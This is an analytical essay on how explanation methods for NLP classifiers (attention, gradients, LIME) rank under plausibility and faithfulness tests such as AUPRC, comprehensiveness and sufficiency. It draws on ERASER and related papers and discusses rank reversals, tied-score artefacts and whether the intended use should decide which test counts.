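DeYoung and colleagues discuss these results only briefly. They note that the gradient and LIME give more comprehensive rationales than attention, that attention's AUPRC suggests it is plausible but not faithful, and that LIME does particularly well on faithfulness. But attention beats the gradient on sufficiency, which they do not comment on, so whether attention counts as "not faithful" depends on the faithfulness score used.

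### Movie Reviews

The methods' ranking changes most clearly on Movie Reviews, which also has the most accurate classifier. Attention scores highest on AUPRC (0.417), followed by gradient (0.385) and LIME (0.280). The order reverses on comprehensiveness, where LIME scores 0.187, gradient 0.142 and attention 0.129.

The AOPC formula counts a zero for the untouched text, so LIME's 0.187 corresponds to an average fall in probability of 0.22 over the five rationale lengths, and attention's 0.129 to a fall of 0.15. Deleting LIME's words therefore lowers the probability by about seven percentage points more than deleting attention's.

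On sufficiency, LIME (0.093) is barely ahead of attention (0.097), followed by the gradient (0.112). All three are far better than random words, which score 0.330. So attention finds words the classifier relies on in these reviews, even though removing LIME's words affects the classifier more.

Attention may agree better with people because annotators mark phrases. In the complete annotations for Movie Reviews, a marked piece averages 12.8 tokens. Attention weights apply to vectors that already mix neighbouring words, so high weights may spread over a phrase, while LIME may rank one or two decisive words high and the rest of the phrase low. This explanation would fit e-SNLI, where the marked pieces are very short and LIME has the best AUPRC. But LIME also has the best AUPRC on FEVER, where the marked pieces are much longer, so phrase length can't be the whole explanation.

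### CoS-E

On CoS-E, random scores agree with the annotators better than LIME does (0.594 against 0.544). Yet LIME is clearly first on both faithfulness tests. Its comprehensiveness, where higher is better, is 0.223, compared with 0.124 for the gradient and 0.080 for attention. Its sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.143, compared with 0.217 for attention and 0.226 for the gradient.

LIME's AUPRC is probably so low here because the classifier relies on different words from the ones people marked, so the score alone doesn't show that LIME's explanations are bad. The classifier answers only 48.7% of the questions correctly, and when it chooses a wrong answer, a faithful explanation will often highlight words that nobody marked as a reason for the right one.

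Attention ranks first on AUPRC, but its scores are close to those of the random baseline on all three tests: 0.606 against 0.594, 0.080 against 0.072, and 0.217 against 0.224. So its first place is weak evidence that attention finds the words people consider important.

The random score is puzzlingly high. Annotators marked about 27% of the text, and a random ordering should score only somewhat above that, even on texts of 28 tokens. Perhaps the calculation left out the five answer options, which contain no marked words. Such a high baseline makes small differences in AUPRC on CoS-E hard to interpret.

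### Counting the rank reversals

Three methods form three pairs per dataset, or 21 pairs in all. DeYoung and colleagues did not count how many pairs change order between tests, so the counts below come from comparing their published values. The last column includes only reversals in which the two methods differ by at least 0.03 on both tests. This threshold is arbitrary but excludes the smallest gaps.

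| Tests compared | Reversed pairs (of 21) | Attention and gradient | Attention and LIME | Gradient and LIME | Reversals with both gaps at least 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC and comprehensiveness | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| AUPRC and sufficiency | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two tests were unrelated, they would rank about half of the pairs in opposite orders. AUPRC and comprehensiveness do this for more than half, so on these datasets a method that better matches human judgments tends to score worse when the test deletes the words it selected. The two faithfulness tests mostly give the same order, and all five exceptions involve attention and the gradient.

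On e-SNLI, however, all three tests give the same ranking, with LIME first, the gradient second and attention last. The classifier has an F1 of 0.960 on this dataset, so the agreement can't be due to a poor model.

### Reversals among hard-selection models

The ranking of models that select their own rationales can also change, even between two scores that both measure agreement with annotators. DeYoung and colleagues tested two versions of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's 2016 model, one trained only on labels and one also trained on human rationales. They also tested two pipelines, an older one that selects whole sentences and one that uses BERT for both stages. Each cell below gives IOU F1, then token F1.

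| Dataset | 2016 model, with rationales | 2016 model, labels only | Sentence pipeline | BERT pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.119 / 0.123 | 0.455 / 0.468 |
| BoolQ | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.050 / 0.127 | 0.052 / 0.134 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.124 / 0.285 | 0.012 / 0.322 | 0.063 / 0.139 | 0.075 / 0.145 |
| FEVER | 0.218 / 0.234 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.540 / 0.523 | 0.835 / 0.812 |
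| MultiRC | 0.271 / 0.456 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.136 / 0.140 | 0.416 / 0.412 |
| CoS-E | 0.255 / 0.331 | 0.000 / 0.000 | not tested | 0.389 / 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.693 / 0.692 | 0.261 / 0.379 | not tested | 0.704 / 0.701 |

On Movie Reviews, the version of the 2016 model that learned from rationales has about ten times the IOU F1 of the labels-only version (0.124 against 0.012), but a lower token F1 (0.285 against 0.322). The labels-only version probably selects many of the right words, but in scattered pieces that are too short to count as matches. A predicted span inside a 13-token human passage, for example, must contain at least seven tokens to match it. Training on rationales seems to have made the model select longer runs of words.

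Only 4 of the 36 pairs of models in the table change order in this way, three on Movie Reviews and one on MultiRC. These reversals are also a different kind of evidence from the soft-scoring results, because each model makes its own predictions and the classifier changes along with the rationale.

Agreement with annotators is also a poor guide to how well a model performs its task. On CoS-E, the BERT pipeline agrees with annotators much more than the 2016 model does, but it answers 34.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.7% for the version of the 2016 model that learned from rationales.

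### How firm the orderings are

The published results have no error bars, and some of the gaps between methods are tiny. On FEVER, attention beats the gradient on AUPRC by 0.003. On Movie Reviews, the gradient beats attention on comprehensiveness by 0.013, but the test set has only 200 reviews. If the difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of 0.2 across reviews, the standard error of the average difference would be $0.2/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.014$, about as large as the gap. On e-SNLI, which has 9,807 test pairs, the same standard deviation would give a standard error of 0.002, far below the gap of 0.075.

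Small gaps between methods are stronger evidence when they are consistent across datasets. If the three methods were interchangeable, each would have a one-in-three chance of coming last on any dataset, and attention would come last on all seven about once in 2,200 times. Its last place on comprehensiveness is therefore unlikely to be luck. Under the same assumption, LIME would come first on at least six datasets less than 1% of the time.

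The other patterns are weaker. By chance, attention would have the best AUPRC on at least five datasets 4.5% of the time. It would beat the gradient on sufficiency on at least five datasets 23% of the time, so that result could easily be chance. Attention's five wins over the gradient on sufficiency are also small, at most 0.015 each. The two faithfulness scores can disagree for good reasons, but ERASER's results are weak evidence that they disagree about attention and the gradient.

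These calculations treat the datasets as independent, even though five of the classifiers share a design. A larger problem is that each dataset has only one classifier. Attention weights are learned along with the rest of the network, so retraining from a different random start could produce different weights and a different ordering. The table also includes only the simplest gradient method, so it doesn't show how Integrated Gradients would rank.

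Some of the classifiers perform so poorly that explaining them is of little use. On BoolQ, the classifier has a macro F1 of 0.471, while random guessing would give about 0.5. On Evidence Inference it scores 0.429, compared with 0.708 for the BERT pipeline. Deleting random words from either dataset leaves the average predicted probability almost unchanged. DeYoung and colleagues observe that differences in comprehensiveness and sufficiency tend to be marginal when a model performs poorly on its task.

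### Attention's AUPRC on the two longest datasets

The gap in AUPRC between attention and the other methods is widest on the same two datasets. Attention scores 0.506 on Evidence Inference and 0.525 on BoolQ, while every other method does about as well as random scores (0.014 and 0.074). Such poor classifiers are unlikely to have learned to attend to the right sentence in an article of several thousand words.

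The ERASER paper's appendix suggests that this result does not come from training the attention weights on human rationales. It describes the soft-scoring classifier as essentially the same as the decoder of the 2016 model, and in that model only the encoder learns from rationales. Such training would also be hard to reconcile with FEVER, where attention has a lower AUPRC than random scores.

A more likely explanation is tied scores. If a method gives all ten words of the invented review the same score, the only point on its precision-recall curve is the one for the whole review, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.3, since three of the ten words are marked. Software that starts every curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1 will join these two points with a straight line. The area below this line is 0.65, so the method gets a respectable AUPRC without ranking any word above another.

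More generally, if annotators marked a share $\pi$ of the tokens and all the scores tie, this calculation gives

$$\text{AUPRC} = \frac{1 + \pi}{2}$$

For Evidence Inference, $\pi$ is about 0.013, so the formula gives 0.507, and attention's actual score is 0.506. For BoolQ, $\pi$ is about 0.066, so the formula gives 0.533, and attention's actual score is 0.525.

This is a known problem with the straight-line method. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) compared ten popular tools and got six different values for the same classifier, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest with 13 teams, one team came first by some calculations and last by others. The paper recommends against joining points with straight lines when scores tie. The documentation for *average_precision_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn,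 also warns that the method "can be too optimistic". That function instead multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point. When all scores are tied, this gives $\pi$. On Evidence Inference, attention would then score 0.013, level with random.

Ties are plausible on such long texts because attention weights add up to 1. Over 4,761 tokens, the average weight is about 0.0002, and rounding could make most of the weights equal. Tied tokens are ranked arbitrarily, so ties would also explain why, on these two datasets, attention does no better than random scores on sufficiency and hardly differs from them on comprehensiveness. This evidence is circumstantial, and the explanation holds only if nearly all the weights tied and ERASER's software drew the curve as ferret does, with scikit-learn's curve function and straight lines between the points.

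With both datasets left out, AUPRC and comprehensiveness still order two-thirds of the pairs differently (10 of 15). But leaving them out weakens the case that attention agrees best with people. Attention would rank first on three of the five remaining datasets. It is clearly above the random baseline on two of those, Movie Reviews and MultiRC, but hardly better than random on the third, CoS-E.

### Which method comes first

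On both faithfulness tests, the gradient ranks first on Evidence Inference and LIME ranks first on the other six datasets, so the tests lead to the same choice if only one method is needed. LIME's lead on sufficiency is at least 0.07 on five of those six datasets but only 0.004 on Movie Reviews. LIME is also the only method that beats random scores on both tests on every dataset, while attention fails to beat them on sufficiency on four.

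Some of this advantage may arise because LIME, like the tests, deletes words. Its weaker result on Evidence Inference may be due to the articles' length, because LIME has to estimate the effects of thousands of words from a limited number of altered copies.

When the test changes from comprehensiveness to AUPRC, the best method changes to attention on five of the seven datasets. If attention's scores on the two longest datasets come from ties, the best method changes only on Movie Reviews, MultiRC and CoS-E.

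## The view that the use should pick the test

People use highlights for different purposes. An editor may want to know whether cutting the highlighted words from a review would change the classifier's answer, while someone in a hurry may want to know whether those words alone would have produced it. If the two questions can have different answers for the same words, tests based on them will sometimes rank explanations in opposite orders, and the purpose of the explanation should decide which test counts. DeYoung and colleagues took this position when they tied the quality of a rationale to its intended use. The best argument for it comes from the ways a classifier can combine words.

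### Either word or both words

In the earlier classifier, either "exciting" or "dazzling" alone raised the probability of "positive" from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose a second classifier requires both words in "never dull" for the same rise.

| Classifier | Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | "exciting" | 0 | 0 |
| Either word is enough | "exciting", "dazzling" | 0.4 | 0 |
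| Both words are needed | "never" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both words are needed | "never", "dull" | 0.4 | 0 |

Neither score is wrong about the one-word rationales. "Exciting" is enough but not needed, and "never" is needed but not enough.

A classifier that combines the two patterns produces a rank reversal. Suppose its probability starts at 0.5, rises by 0.2 if the review contains "exciting" or "dazzling", and rises by another 0.2 if it contains both "never" and "dull". A review with all four words gets 0.9. The rationale "exciting" has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.2, while "never" has 0.2 and 0.4. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so "never" does better on the first test and "exciting" on the second. Both rationales are one word long and all the scores are exact, so neither length nor noise can be the cause.

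The same pattern appears when we count predictions instead of measuring drops in probability. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) define a word's probability of sufficiency as the share of texts containing it that get the prediction, and its probability of necessity as the share of texts with the prediction that contain the word. They compare these to precision and recall, respectively. If all four combinations of two words are equally common, "exciting" scores 1 on sufficiency and 2/3 on necessity, while "never" scores 1/2 on sufficiency and 1 on necessity.

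These numbers depend on which texts one counts. If "exciting" and "dazzling" nearly always occurred together, the necessity of "exciting" would be close to 1. Watson and colleagues therefore make the user specify the set of texts, which they call the context. They also think sufficiency is more important than necessity in most applications, so people who accept both concepts may still disagree about which to use by default.

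### The rationale and the rest of the text

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are closely related mathematically. Let $r^c$ be the complement of the rationale, meaning all the words outside it. Deleting $r$ leaves exactly the text that one gets by keeping only $r^c$, so

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(r) = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j = m(x)_j - m(r^c)_j = \text{sufficiency}(r^c)$$

In the invented film review, the rationale's comprehensiveness of 0.35 is also the sufficiency score of the six leftover words. A rationale is therefore more comprehensive the worse the rest of the text substitutes for the whole. The two scores are equal only if both tests remove words in the same way, so the equality fails if one test deletes words and the other replaces them with blanks.

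*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* included a comprehensiveness condition on the leftover text for a practical reason. Without it, an encoder could select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, and the decoder could learn this code. The rationale would be short and sufficient but would explain nothing. The condition rules this out because all the real evidence would still be in the leftover text. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency thus began as joint requirements, meant to prevent different failures.

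They give the same ranking if every word adds a fixed amount to the probability. Comprehensiveness is then the total for the words in the rationale, and sufficiency is the total for the others. The two scores add up to the same number for every rationale, so any gain on one is an equal gain on the other. For other classifiers, writing $\varnothing$ for the empty text and leaving out the class $j$,

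$$\text{comprehensiveness}(r) + \text{sufficiency}(r) = \big[m(x) - m(\varnothing)\big] + I(r)$$

$$I(r) = m(x) - m(r) - m(x \setminus r) + m(\varnothing)$$

The term $I(r)$ measures the interaction between the rationale and the rest of the text. In the two-word examples, it is −0.4 for "exciting", which the other word can replace, and +0.4 for "never", which depends on the other word. Two rationales for the same text can switch ranks between tests only if their interaction terms differ.

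ERASER's scores show that such differences occur in trained classifiers. The bracketed part is the same for every method applied to the same classifier and texts, so if the classifier were additive, the two AOPC scores would add up to the same total for every method. On Movie Reviews the totals differ: 0.226 for attention, 0.254 for the gradient, 0.280 for LIME and 0.388 for random scores. Some of this interaction may be the classifier's reaction to broken text rather than redundancy.

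*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested whether the words people mark as rationales interact. It dropped random shares of the words from each human rationale and recalculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The rationales for film reviews stayed sufficient as they lost words, so many of the words were either irrelevant or redundant. Comprehensiveness fell quickly, which suggests redundancy, because dropped words return to the remaining text and irrelevant ones would not restore the prediction. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, the words mostly depended on one another. Yet ERASER's tests all ranked the methods the same way on e-SNLI, so interactions between words can reverse the ranking from one test to another but don't always do so.

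### Asking for both

One could try to avoid the choice by requiring a rationale to pass both tests. In the two-word examples, the pair of words always does. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) develops this idea for models in general. It looks for a small set of features that minimises

$$\alpha \cdot \Delta_{\text{suf}} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \Delta_{\text{nec}}$$

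Here $\Delta_{\text{suf}}$ is the distance between the model's output for the selected features and its original output. $\Delta_{\text{nec}}$ is the distance between its output without those features and its output given no information about the input. If the combined error is $\epsilon$, then $\Delta_{\text{suf}}$ is at most $\epsilon/\alpha$ and $\Delta_{\text{nec}}$ is at most $\epsilon/(1-\alpha)$.

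Meeting both requirements can make a rationale longer. The paper proves that a set meeting both exists under certain conditions, one of which is that adding features never spoils a good set. This set is at least as long as the longer of the two separate solutions, and shorter than the two put together. The extra length may be acceptable when the rationale can grow, but ERASER gives every method the same number of words, so a method may have room for one redundant word but not both. Someone then has to choose $\alpha$, and it makes sense to base that choice on what the rationale is for.

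### Three tests and three winners

Shanklin and colleagues give the most developed version of the argument. They call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, the tests rank two explanations in opposite orders, with no tie on either test.

Their proof adds a third test, infidelity, to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If $\phi$ is the list of scores that an explanation gives the features, $I$ is a change subtracted from the input, and $s$ is the model's output, then

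$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

This measure is the average squared error from using the scores to predict how far the output will fall. In the proof, each change removes one of four features, so a perfect explanation gives each feature a score equal to the fall its removal causes.

Here $s$ is the model's output, with 1 marking a feature that is present and 0 one that is absent. The full input gives $s(1111) = 20$. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The outputs for the relevant pairs are $s(1100) = 1$, $s(0110) = 7$, $s(0011) = 6$ and $s(1001) = 5$. The earlier comparison of features 2 and 3 with features 3 and 4 used the same model, with its outputs divided by 20. Each explanation's rationale is its two highest-scoring features.

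| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation ranks first on one test. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature but comes last on both of ERASER's faithfulness scores. This happens because features 3 and 4 each largely make up for the loss of the other. Removing feature 3 lowers the model's output by 2 and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. A test that removes one feature at a time cannot detect this redundancy.

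The table also shows the complement identity. Features 1 and 2 are the complement of features 3 and 4, so the first row's scores of 19 and 14 appear in reverse order in the last row.

### Eight tests in one format

Shanklin and colleagues then describe each test by three components:

- **Comparisons** are the altered inputs on which one runs the model.
- **The assessment** specifies which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
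- **Aggregation** is the rule for combining the assessments into one number, usually an average.

They call the resulting formula a faithfulness functional. One may not consult the model's outputs when choosing the altered inputs, and the assessment may use the model only through its outputs for the original and altered inputs. For an ordinary numerical assessment, improving one result must never lower the total. The explanation must also affect either the comparisons or the assessment. A reconstruction succeeds if it equals the original score up to a positive rescaling and a shift, with the sign reversed where lower is better. A successful reconstruction therefore ranks explanations exactly as the original test does.

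They rebuild eight tests this way and sort them into three families:

| Family | Test | Change to the input | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Apply a chosen set of changes | The scores predict the size of each change in output |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features | The sets' total scores correlate with the falls in output |
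| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Delete the rationale | The output falls |
| Dependence | AOPC | Alter the top-ranked features at several lengths | The output falls early |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Add noise to the top-ranked features | The output changes in either direction |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Keep only the rationale | The output stays high |
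| Retained support and invariance | Insertion AUC | Restore the top-ranked parts of a blurred image | The output rises early |
| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Add noise to the other features | The output hardly changes |

The format makes small differences between tests easy to find. Comprehensiveness and AOPC have the same assessment and differ only in their comparisons. The prediction gap on important features also alters the top-ranked features, but it uses the absolute change. If altering a word raises the probability by 0.2, comprehensiveness counts the change as −0.2 and the prediction gap counts it as +0.2. The better choice depends on whether the user wants words that supported the answer or words that influenced it in any way.

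### Incomplete, contested or badly measured

Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons why tests of the same property can disagree. People may hold rival ideas of what the property is, as they do with fairness and privacy. They may share a general idea but define it precisely in different ways. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use instruments with different errors.

Shanklin and colleagues think the second reason fits faithfulness best. All eight tests judge accuracy against the model's actual outputs, so they do not express rival ideas. Measurement error does not explain the differences either, since each test is a formula for a different quantity. If two thermometers disagree, a better thermometer can show which is wrong, but better measurement would not make the three columns of the four-feature table agree.

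Supporters of this view have a second argument that does not depend on the table. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A highlight could mean that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough for it, so it is not a definite claim on its own. A list of scores could be a set of predictions about changes in the output, an importance ranking, or just a way of picking the top few words. Requiring faithfulness doesn't determine which reading is right, so the choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used.

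The second argument is stronger than the first. The restrictions on the functional exclude any test that uses more than the model's outputs, so the tests in the table were bound to share a standard. A researcher might instead hold that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through the highlighted words. Shanklin and colleagues mention this possible rival, but the table could not have included a test based on it. They do limit their conclusion to the kinds of tests they consider.

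### What readers take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg had already described heat-maps as claims about which parts of the input matter more, and erasure tests as a way to check those claims. They found no consistent definition of faithfulness in the literature, only three assumptions behind the various tests. The first, discussed earlier, is that parts of the input contribute independently. The second is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The third is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method can violate one assumption and satisfy another, so their survey gave a reason to expect tests to conflict.

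Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, goes further and calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Its main example is hard selection. A reviewer might find a film about the history of Iran interesting but be disappointed that it is so short. An encoder that has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews could settle on "negative" for that reason but pass the decoder only "disappointed", a word that people would accept as a reason. The rationale is faithful by the usual standard because the decoder read nothing else, but it gives the reader a false idea of why the model chose "negative".

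Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves, are enough to predict the model's decision. For the 2016 model on film reviews from IMDB, a separate classifier that received only these positions predicted the decision 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's design allows the decoder to use this pattern, though the result does not prove that it did. The decision in ERASER not to test these models for faithfulness therefore depends on a narrow reading of what their highlights mean.

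The paper lists eight things readers might take a highlight to mean, including that the marked text is sufficient for the decision, that it contains all the information behind the decision, and that the model selected it before or after deciding. ERASER's sufficiency score relates to the first of these, and its comprehensiveness score comes close to testing the second. Neither score measures when the selection happened, which matters if readers think the highlight is a summary the model made before deciding.

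For people who want supporting evidence, Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different procedure. The model first decides from the full text, then selects some words, and must then reach the same decision from those words alone. This guarantees that the words support the decision, but explicitly does not guarantee that they are all the evidence. In ERASER's terms, this use requires a form of sufficiency rather than comprehensiveness.

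*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) draws a related distinction between evidence and its interpretation. An attention weight would be evidence, which has no meaning until someone interprets it. On this account, the question of whether attention is faithful is too vague, because the answer depends on how someone interprets the weights.

Shanklin and colleagues agree that a test should depend on what the explanation is taken to claim. They add that the choice of claim must itself be justified, and they look for that justification in the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. They apply this approach to the reasons US lenders must give when they deny credit, where it settles some choices but not others.

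### Does the framework explain the disagreement?

A sceptic could say that the functional only describes the disagreement in new notation, and that is true of the reconstructions themselves. They match the original rankings by design, so no experiment could refute them. Shanklin and colleagues also accept that one could divide some tests into different components.

But the broader view could be shown to be false, because it implies that better measurement will not make the tests agree. This holds in the four-feature model, but for real classifiers it is less clear how much of the disagreement is measurement error, partly because there is no obvious way to remove a word. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) notes that different treatments of "missing" features change both the explanations and the scores used to evaluate them. Shanklin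 and colleagues leave open whether choosing a treatment is part of defining the quantity or of measuring it.

Another difficulty is that rank non-equivalence concerns a single prediction, while ERASER reports averages over many. Two tests can rank methods differently on average even if they agree about every text. Suppose the evidence from different words adds up to $t$, and the classifier turns it into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. Two reviews each contain evidence worth 6. Method A finds words worth 5 in the first review and 1 in the second, while method B finds words worth 3 in both. A rationale worth $t$ has a comprehensiveness of $\sigma(6) - \sigma(6 - t)$ and a sufficiency of $\sigma(6) - \sigma(t)$.

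| | Comprehensiveness, A | Comprehensiveness, B | Sufficiency, A | Sufficiency, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 0.266 | 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| Second review | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.266 | 0.045 |
| Average | 0.135 | 0.045 | 0.135 | 0.045 |

A scores better than B on both tests for the first review, and worse on both for the second. But on average A does better on comprehensiveness and B does better on sufficiency, because a method that is sometimes very good and sometimes very bad does well on one test and badly on the other. ERASER's five reversals between attention and the gradient could have arisen this way. Telling the two explanations apart would require the scores for individual texts.

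The view also doesn't predict which method will score best. It is consistent with attention coming last on comprehensiveness, but gives no reason to expect this on all seven datasets. In ERASER, the best method was the same under both faithfulness tests, although they measure different things. The view is more useful for explaining the larger reversal between AUPRC and comprehensiveness, since AUPRC measures plausibility and comprehensiveness measures faithfulness.

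A user who settles on one test may not need to compare existing methods. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the order of the tokens, not the size of their scores. It searches directly for an order that scores well, using a beam search, which builds a ranking while keeping only the most promising candidates. Someone who wants the most comprehensive rationale could do this instead of choosing between LIME and the gradient. The quality of the result would still depend on how well the test matches the user's purpose.

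### Tests that retrain the model or look inside it

The functional covers tests that change the input to a fixed model. Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR, a 2019 test that removes the top-ranked features from the data and retrains the model. Retraining changes what the test can show. If a developer removed "exciting" from every review and trained again, the new classifier could rely on "dazzling" and do just as well. That result would show that the data contains a substitute for "exciting", but not whether the original classifier used it.

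Tests that alter a model's internal activations also fall outside the functional, because the resulting output need not correspond to any altered input. The distinction between sufficiency and necessity still applies to them. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain a technique that copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a language model could be run on "The Colosseum is in" and on "The Louvre is in", with some activations from the first run copied into the second. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations were sufficient to restore Rome. Copying activations from the second run into the first shows which ones were necessary to keep Rome as the answer.

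Suppose one component of the network produces the answer from two earlier ones. If it needs both, disrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back. If either is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but disrupting one has no effect. The two-word classifiers behave the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda point to real cases of redundancy, such as attention heads that take over when researchers disable another head. These heads usually compensate only partly. In one study they replaced about 70% of the lost effect, so a necessity test would still detect the original head but would understate its importance.

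The complement identity does not apply as neatly to components inside a network. A late component already contains the results of earlier ones, so restoring it can restore the answer while the earlier components remain disrupted. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", restoring a single neuron is enough, but disruption shows that an earlier attention head and the embeddings of both words are also necessary.

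Internal tests also raise again the possibility that faithfulness is a contested idea. Two networks that give the same output for every possible text will get identical results on all eight tests in the table, even if they compute that output differently. This is no problem for people who assume that identical predictions mean identical reasoning, but people who reject that assumption will want a test that examines the computation inside the network. Knowing the use may not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a model's reasons are.

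## The view that one family of methods wins overall

A developer often has to choose an explanation method before knowing how people will use the highlights, so may want the one with the best average over several tests. Atanasova and colleagues made the best case for choosing this way in 2020, concluding that gradient methods perform best on all the tasks and classifiers they tried. In ERASER, however, LIME had beaten the gradient on faithfulness almost everywhere.

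### From thirteen properties to five measures

They started from Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's list of thirteen properties. Four of these describe a method: the form its explanations can take, how much it relies on the model's internals, how many kinds of model it works with, and how much computation it needs. The other nine describe individual explanations. They include fidelity, stability, comprehensibility, certainty (whether the explanation reflects the model's confidence) and consistency (whether models with similar predictions get similar explanations).

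More of a property isn't always better. *Properties of Explanations* points out that two models can make similar predictions from different features, and then their explanations should differ. Atanasova and colleagues therefore compare what happens inside the models rather than their predictions. They turned the ideas they could measure into five scores.

**Agreement with human rationales** is the mean average precision of the word scores against the annotators' markings. Average precision measures the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) without joining its points with straight lines, which can distort the area when scores are tied. The word scores explain the true label, even when the classifier predicts a different one.

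**Confidence indication** measures how well an explanation predicts the classifier's confidence. An explanation method can score every word for every class, and when the classifier is confident, the scores should be high for the predicted class and low for the others. With two classes, one adds up the difference between each word's two scores, and a logistic regression predicts the classifier's probability from the total. The measure is the mean absolute error of that prediction, so lower is better.

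**Faithfulness** is an erasure test. It masks the highest-scoring 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and records the classifier's performance on the whole test set each time. The measure is the area under the resulting curve, and a low area is good because it means performance fell early.

**Rationale consistency** tests whether copies of a model that process a text similarly also get similar explanations. The copies share one architecture, but some are trained from different random seeds and others have random, untrained weights. For each text and pair of copies, one calculates the distance between their internal activations and the distance between their explanations. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two distances.

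**Dataset consistency** applies the same idea to pairs of texts and a single classifier. Atanasova and colleagues used the 2,000 pairs with the most words in common and 2,000 other pairs chosen at random.

They applied these measures to three tasks: e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and tweet sentiment. For each task they trained an LSTM, a Transformer (BERT) and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short word patterns. This gave nine settings, each trained with five random seeds.

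The gradient methods were the simple gradient, input times gradient and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. Each had two versions, one that averages a token's values and one that takes their L2 norm, the length of the vector they form. The other methods were occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME. The comparison did not include Integrated Gradients or attention weights.

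### The gradient's lead

Atanasova and colleagues rescaled the five measures to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and averaged them. They do not give the rescaling formula. The gradient column below shows the best of the six versions.

| Setting | Gradient | LIME | Shapley sampling | Occlusion | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, e-SNLI | 0.796 | **0.809** | 0.479 | 0.523 | 0.201 |
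| Transformer, Movie Reviews | **0.687** | 0.604 | 0.481 | 0.323 | 0.517 |
| Transformer, tweets | **0.754** | 0.553 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.185 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | **0.881** | 0.571 | 0.460 | 0.554 | 0.209 |
| CNN, Movie Reviews | **0.796** | 0.572 | 0.648 | 0.411 | 0.468 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.636 | **0.681** | 0.630 | 0.594 | 0.384 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | **0.820** | 0.759 | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.166 |
| LSTM, Movie Reviews | **0.685** | 0.233 | 0.605 | 0.589 | 0.343 |
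| LSTM, tweets | **0.720** | 0.630 | 0.526 | 0.681 | 0.225 |

LIME ranks first in two of the nine settings, and the three L2 gradient versions rank first in the other seven. If the settings were independent, chance would give the L2 versions that many first places less than 1% of the time. A gradient method also ranks first or second in all nine settings, but this is weaker evidence because six of the nine methods are gradient versions. If the order were random, at least one of the six would reach the top two in a given setting 11 times out of 12, and in all nine settings about 46% of the time.

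Gradient methods also need much less computation. On e-SNLI with the Transformer, Shapley value sampling needed about 330 times as much as the simple gradient, and on Movie Reviews about 4,500 times as much. The average doesn't include computation, so speed is a further reason to prefer gradient methods.

### Where the lead comes from

The detailed results show which family has the best method on each property. These counts come from Atanasova and colleagues' tables and cover the nine settings:

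| Property | Gradient | Occlusion or Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rationales | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Faithfulness | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence indication | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Rationale consistency | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Dataset consistency | 3 | 3 | 3 |

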